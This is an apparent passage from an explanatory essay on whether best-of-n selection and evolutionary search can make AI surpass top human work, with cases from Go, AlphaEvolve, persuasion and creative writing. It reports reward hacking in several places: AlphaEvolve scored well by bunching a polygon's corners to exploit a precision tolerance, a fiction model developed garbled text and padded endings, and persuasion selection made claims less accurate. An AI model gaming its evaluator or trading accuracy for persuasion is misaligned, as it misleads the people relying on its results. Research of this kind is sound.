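| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | No matches reported |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | No matches reported |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, and the version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. The comparison with the best humans is indirect, but the margins are large enough to leave little doubt that AlphaGo Zero was stronger.

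Without search, the network has an Elo rating of 3,055 and would win only about 2% of games against AlphaGo Lee. Lee Sedol won one of his five games against AlphaGo Lee, which would put him roughly 240 points below it and more than 400 above the network alone. Five games under different time limits give only a crude estimate, but nothing in the paper suggests that the network alone could beat the best humans.

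The hypothetical is about a model's ordinary output, which is a single draw. AlphaGo Zero searched before choosing its superhuman moves, so they are more like the output of best-of-n. Still, after more than a thousand rounds of distillation, the network without search played nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors. A language model that reasons at length before answering can do some search within a single draw, so the difference between a single draw and best-of-n may be smaller for essays than for Go.

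Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, with a network of the same architecture trained to predict human experts' moves. The imitating network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred previously unknown variations.

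Go has two advantages that essays lack. Its rules identify the winner of a game between two superhuman players as reliably as between two beginners. The program's opponent also improves as the program does, so winning never becomes too easy to be informative.

### Programs that beat published mathematical results

In some mathematical problems, the goal is to find an object with the best possible score, such as the largest set of points that satisfies a rule. A computer can check each candidate exactly, and the natural human standard is the best published result.

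In January 2024, Romera-Paredes and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on FunSearch, an early Google DeepMind system that used selection to search for mathematical constructions. A language model wrote short programs that built the constructions, a computer scored the results, and the best programs went into the prompt for the next attempts. One problem asks for the largest set of points in a grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had contained 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

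FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite hundreds of lines of code instead of 10 to 20, and needs thousands of samples from a language model instead of millions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A language model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes modified versions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program, and the high-scoring programs become the basis for the next generation.

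In the mode used most often, each program is itself a search method, with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A single call to the language model can therefore result in millions of candidates being tested. Methods that search broadly tend to do well at first, and methods that make fine adjustments do better later.

AlphaEvolve is also designed to preserve variety. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores enter the database, but the system balances their scores against differences in features such as length and complexity. A slightly worse program that works in an unusual way can therefore stay in the database long enough to lead to a better one.

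Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several cases, and fell short on others. In one of the improvements, it beat the published bound for an inequality about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The cheapest way to beat that bound was to run a small language model many times, which cost a few dollars.

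Adding a weaker model sometimes helped even when a stronger one was available. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's ideas were worse on average but more varied. Based on the breeder's equation, we would expect that added variety to help when the candidates otherwise differ little. On a harder problem, however, the weaker model never found the most elaborate constructions.

The approach does not depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that runs a similar evolutionary search with openly available models, and reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

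These results surpass the best human work in the sense that the new objects score higher than any that people had published. But the loop improves the collection of programs without training the language model, so the model's ordinary answer to a new problem is no better afterwards. A published record is also only the best result so far, and on some problems few people may have tried hard. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

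### When exact scoring goes wrong

An evaluator can apply its rules perfectly and still reward the wrong thing if people translated the problem into code imperfectly. Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's co-authors, described an example on his blog in November 2025. The researchers wanted a polygon in which every corner was equally far from four others. Their code treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, so AlphaEvolve scored well without solving the problem by putting many of the corners in almost the same place.

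This flaw was easy to see, so the researchers could fix it, but they might have mistaken a subtler one for a discovery. Georgiev and colleagues say that the choice of verifier greatly affects the quality of the results.

Designing a good evaluator can also take much longer than running the search, although Georgiev and colleagues usually spent no more than a few hours preparing a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Part of the human contribution to these results is therefore the design of the evaluator.

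Formal proof offers stronger protection than testing. On one geometric problem, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, which the evaluator had tested in only some cases. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that it worked in every case, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a language that a computer could check.

### Summaries that people preferred

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) reported an early success with a learned judge in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, then used reinforcement learning to train language models against it. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the reference summaries 61% of the time.

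The reference summaries are a weak stand-in for the best human work. Reddit users wrote these short summaries of their own posts for other forum users, and each post had only one. A professional editor would have written much better summaries, and the best of fifty editors would have done better still. The experiment shows that a learned reward can take a model past casual human writing, which is far below the standard in the hypothetical.

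### Persuasion: the effect of selection alone

Researchers can measure persuasion without anyone judging quality. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

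In some conversations, the researchers used a reward model to select the AI's replies. They had trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, a language model generated at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Other conversations used the same language models without this step, so the experiment isolates the effect of selection.

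For two Llama models that the researchers had trained only for general conversation, selection increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. For models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies varied less, which gave the reward model less to choose from.

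They also tried fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This resembles the training step in repeated best-of-n, but it added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. One possible reason is that some conversations ranked highly because the participant was easy to persuade, so a model could learn little from them. The reward model could average out differences between participants across thousands of conversations. Gui and colleagues also found only a marginal improvement from plain fine-tuning on winners.

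Selection also made the Llama models less truthful. The share of their claims that an automated fact-checker rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. The reward model predicted changes of mind, so its objective did not favor a true claim over an equally persuasive false one.

Every persuader in those experiments was an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash bonuses. The next table shows how much more the AI models changed people's opinions than each human group did.

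| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among online workers | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

The best individual, a debater who had received extra coaching, had an estimated effect 4 points below the AI average. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who talked to a professional canvasser.

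The AI models' lead came from writing faster and at greater length. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI models to human speed and length, they matched the coached debaters, who were some of the best human persuaders, but did not surpass them. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

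These experiments provide little evidence about selection by a reward model, because the researchers used a prompt to give the AI models their strategy, and the paper describes no reward model choosing among candidate replies. For scale, the 0.63 points that selection added to company-trained models in 2025 is about a seventh of the AI models' lead over the elite debaters in 2026.

### Creative writing and expert judges

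In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) report the most direct test of best-of-n on prose. They trained reward models on AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had then edited. The models learned to rank the edited versions above the originals and to predict the scores each paragraph received before and after editing.

The researchers then collected 100 first drafts from two language models, covering fiction, non-fiction and marketing. For each draft, a model trained to imitate professional editing wrote 20 revisions, and the best reward model picked one. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, the selected revision and a randomly chosen revision, with three writers ranking each set.

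| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| First draft | 2.26 |
| Randomly chosen revision | 2.09 |
| Revision with the highest score | 1.58 |

Revision alone improved the average rank by 0.17, and selection improved it by another 0.51. The test probably understates the effect of selection, because the researchers first discarded every revision that scored below the original draft, so even the randomly chosen revisions had been through mild selection.

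When comparing two versions, the writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time. Agreement was close to chance when the scores were similar and reached 80% when they differed by more than 3 points on a 10-point scale. Selection at 66% agreement achieves about half the gain of selection by a perfect judge, according to the earlier bell-curve calculation. That estimate may be too high, because the comparisons included revisions chosen for their high scores.

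Other tests suggest that the reward model may have learned partly to avoid the habits of AI writing. On one set of comparisons between human and AI writing, it agreed with experts 99.8% of the time, but a commercial detector of AI-written text, which was not trained to judge quality, scored 100%. When both passages were by people, the reward model's agreement with experts fell to 67.3%. Avoiding the habits of AI writing helps improve a poor draft, but it doesn't show how to improve writing that already resembles good human prose.

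The test involved a single round, and nobody compared the selected revisions with human writing. The researchers say the results are far from expert quality. In a separate analysis without best-of-n, they retrained the reward model on published human work and used it to score passages by award-winning authors, creative-writing students and language models. The median score was 8.9 for the award-winning authors and 8.6 for the students. The newest language models reached about 7.0 when their prompts described the content in detail. The comparison is partly circular, because the reward model had been trained to give award-winning work a 10. The language models also date from early 2025 or before.

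AI later beat trained writers in a blind comparison, but through fine-tuning rather than best-of-n selection. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from creative-writing programmes and three language models imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples in a prompt, expert judges preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time. After the models were fine-tuned on the authors' complete works, the judges preferred the AI writing 62% of the time.

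The improvement came from imitating outstanding human work, so it is not evidence for selection. The human opponents were capable and had a fair chance. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes a closely related study in which such writers were paid $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. But the best human writers in this comparison would be the 50 authors whose styles the models were copying.

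Non-expert judges preferred the AI writing in both conditions, including the one where experts strongly preferred the human writing. If these judges had supplied the labels for repeated selection, the selected writing could have looked superhuman from the start while experts still thought it worse than a student's work.

Automated judges can make the same mistake. In Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's tests, GPT-4o agreed with experts on only 7.5% of the comparisons between human and AI writing, while the detector got all of them right. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that standard AI judges undervalue expert human writing, and argues that non-experts' preferences cannot show that writing is superhuman. Its solution is to train a reward model to score published papers, prize-winning fiction and encyclopedia articles above the current model's output.

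That gives the model a high standard to aim for without hiring experts. It also limits how good the model can get, because the training always treats the human text as better. If the model wrote something better than the prize-winning story, training would still teach the reward model to score it lower.

Long training against a learned judge of fiction has also produced a series of unwanted habits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists the penalties that one system added as it detected problems in a model's stories. By step 15 of training, it was penalising fragments of garbled text; by step 25, stories that ran far too long; and by step 50, sentimental endings that kept restating the theme. It was still adding penalties at step 85. Each penalty removes a fault only after someone or something has noticed it.

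### One round, many rounds and unpublished methods

Of the cases above, only the game-playing systems repeatedly trained a model on the results of a search or selection step.

| Case | Judge | Rounds | Strongest human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration in Hex | Rules of the game | Three large rounds, or many small ones | None |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of the game | About 1,160 | Best players, through programs that had beaten them |
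| AlphaEvolve | Scoring code | Many, without training the language model | Best published results |
| Reddit summaries | Learned reward model | Reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n | Forum users |
| Persuasion, 2025 | Learned reward model | One | None |
| Persuasion, 2026 | No reward-model selection described | None | Elite debaters |
| Revised paragraphs | Learned reward model | One | None |
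| Imitating acclaimed authors | No selection | None | Trained writers |

No case combines a learned judge, many rounds of best-of-n with training on the winners, and a comparison with the best human work. The experiments with learned judges show that a single round can help, and the games show that gains can compound over many rounds when the judge is exact.

The strongest current models don't show whether selection can produce better work than the best humans. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the models that beat the elite debaters and canvassers, and their developers probably use some form of selection. But the developers do not publish their full training methods. The results could also come from a larger model, better data, human demonstrations, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, so selection may have contributed a lot or almost nothing.

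In persuasion experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that were thought to be the same size and to differ only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. The newer version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive, more than five times the average gain from adding best-of-n to company-trained models. Outsiders could not tell which change in training caused the improvement.

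To show that selection made a model better than the best humans, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one on the highest-scoring outputs and one on randomly chosen outputs, and have experts compare both with the best human work.
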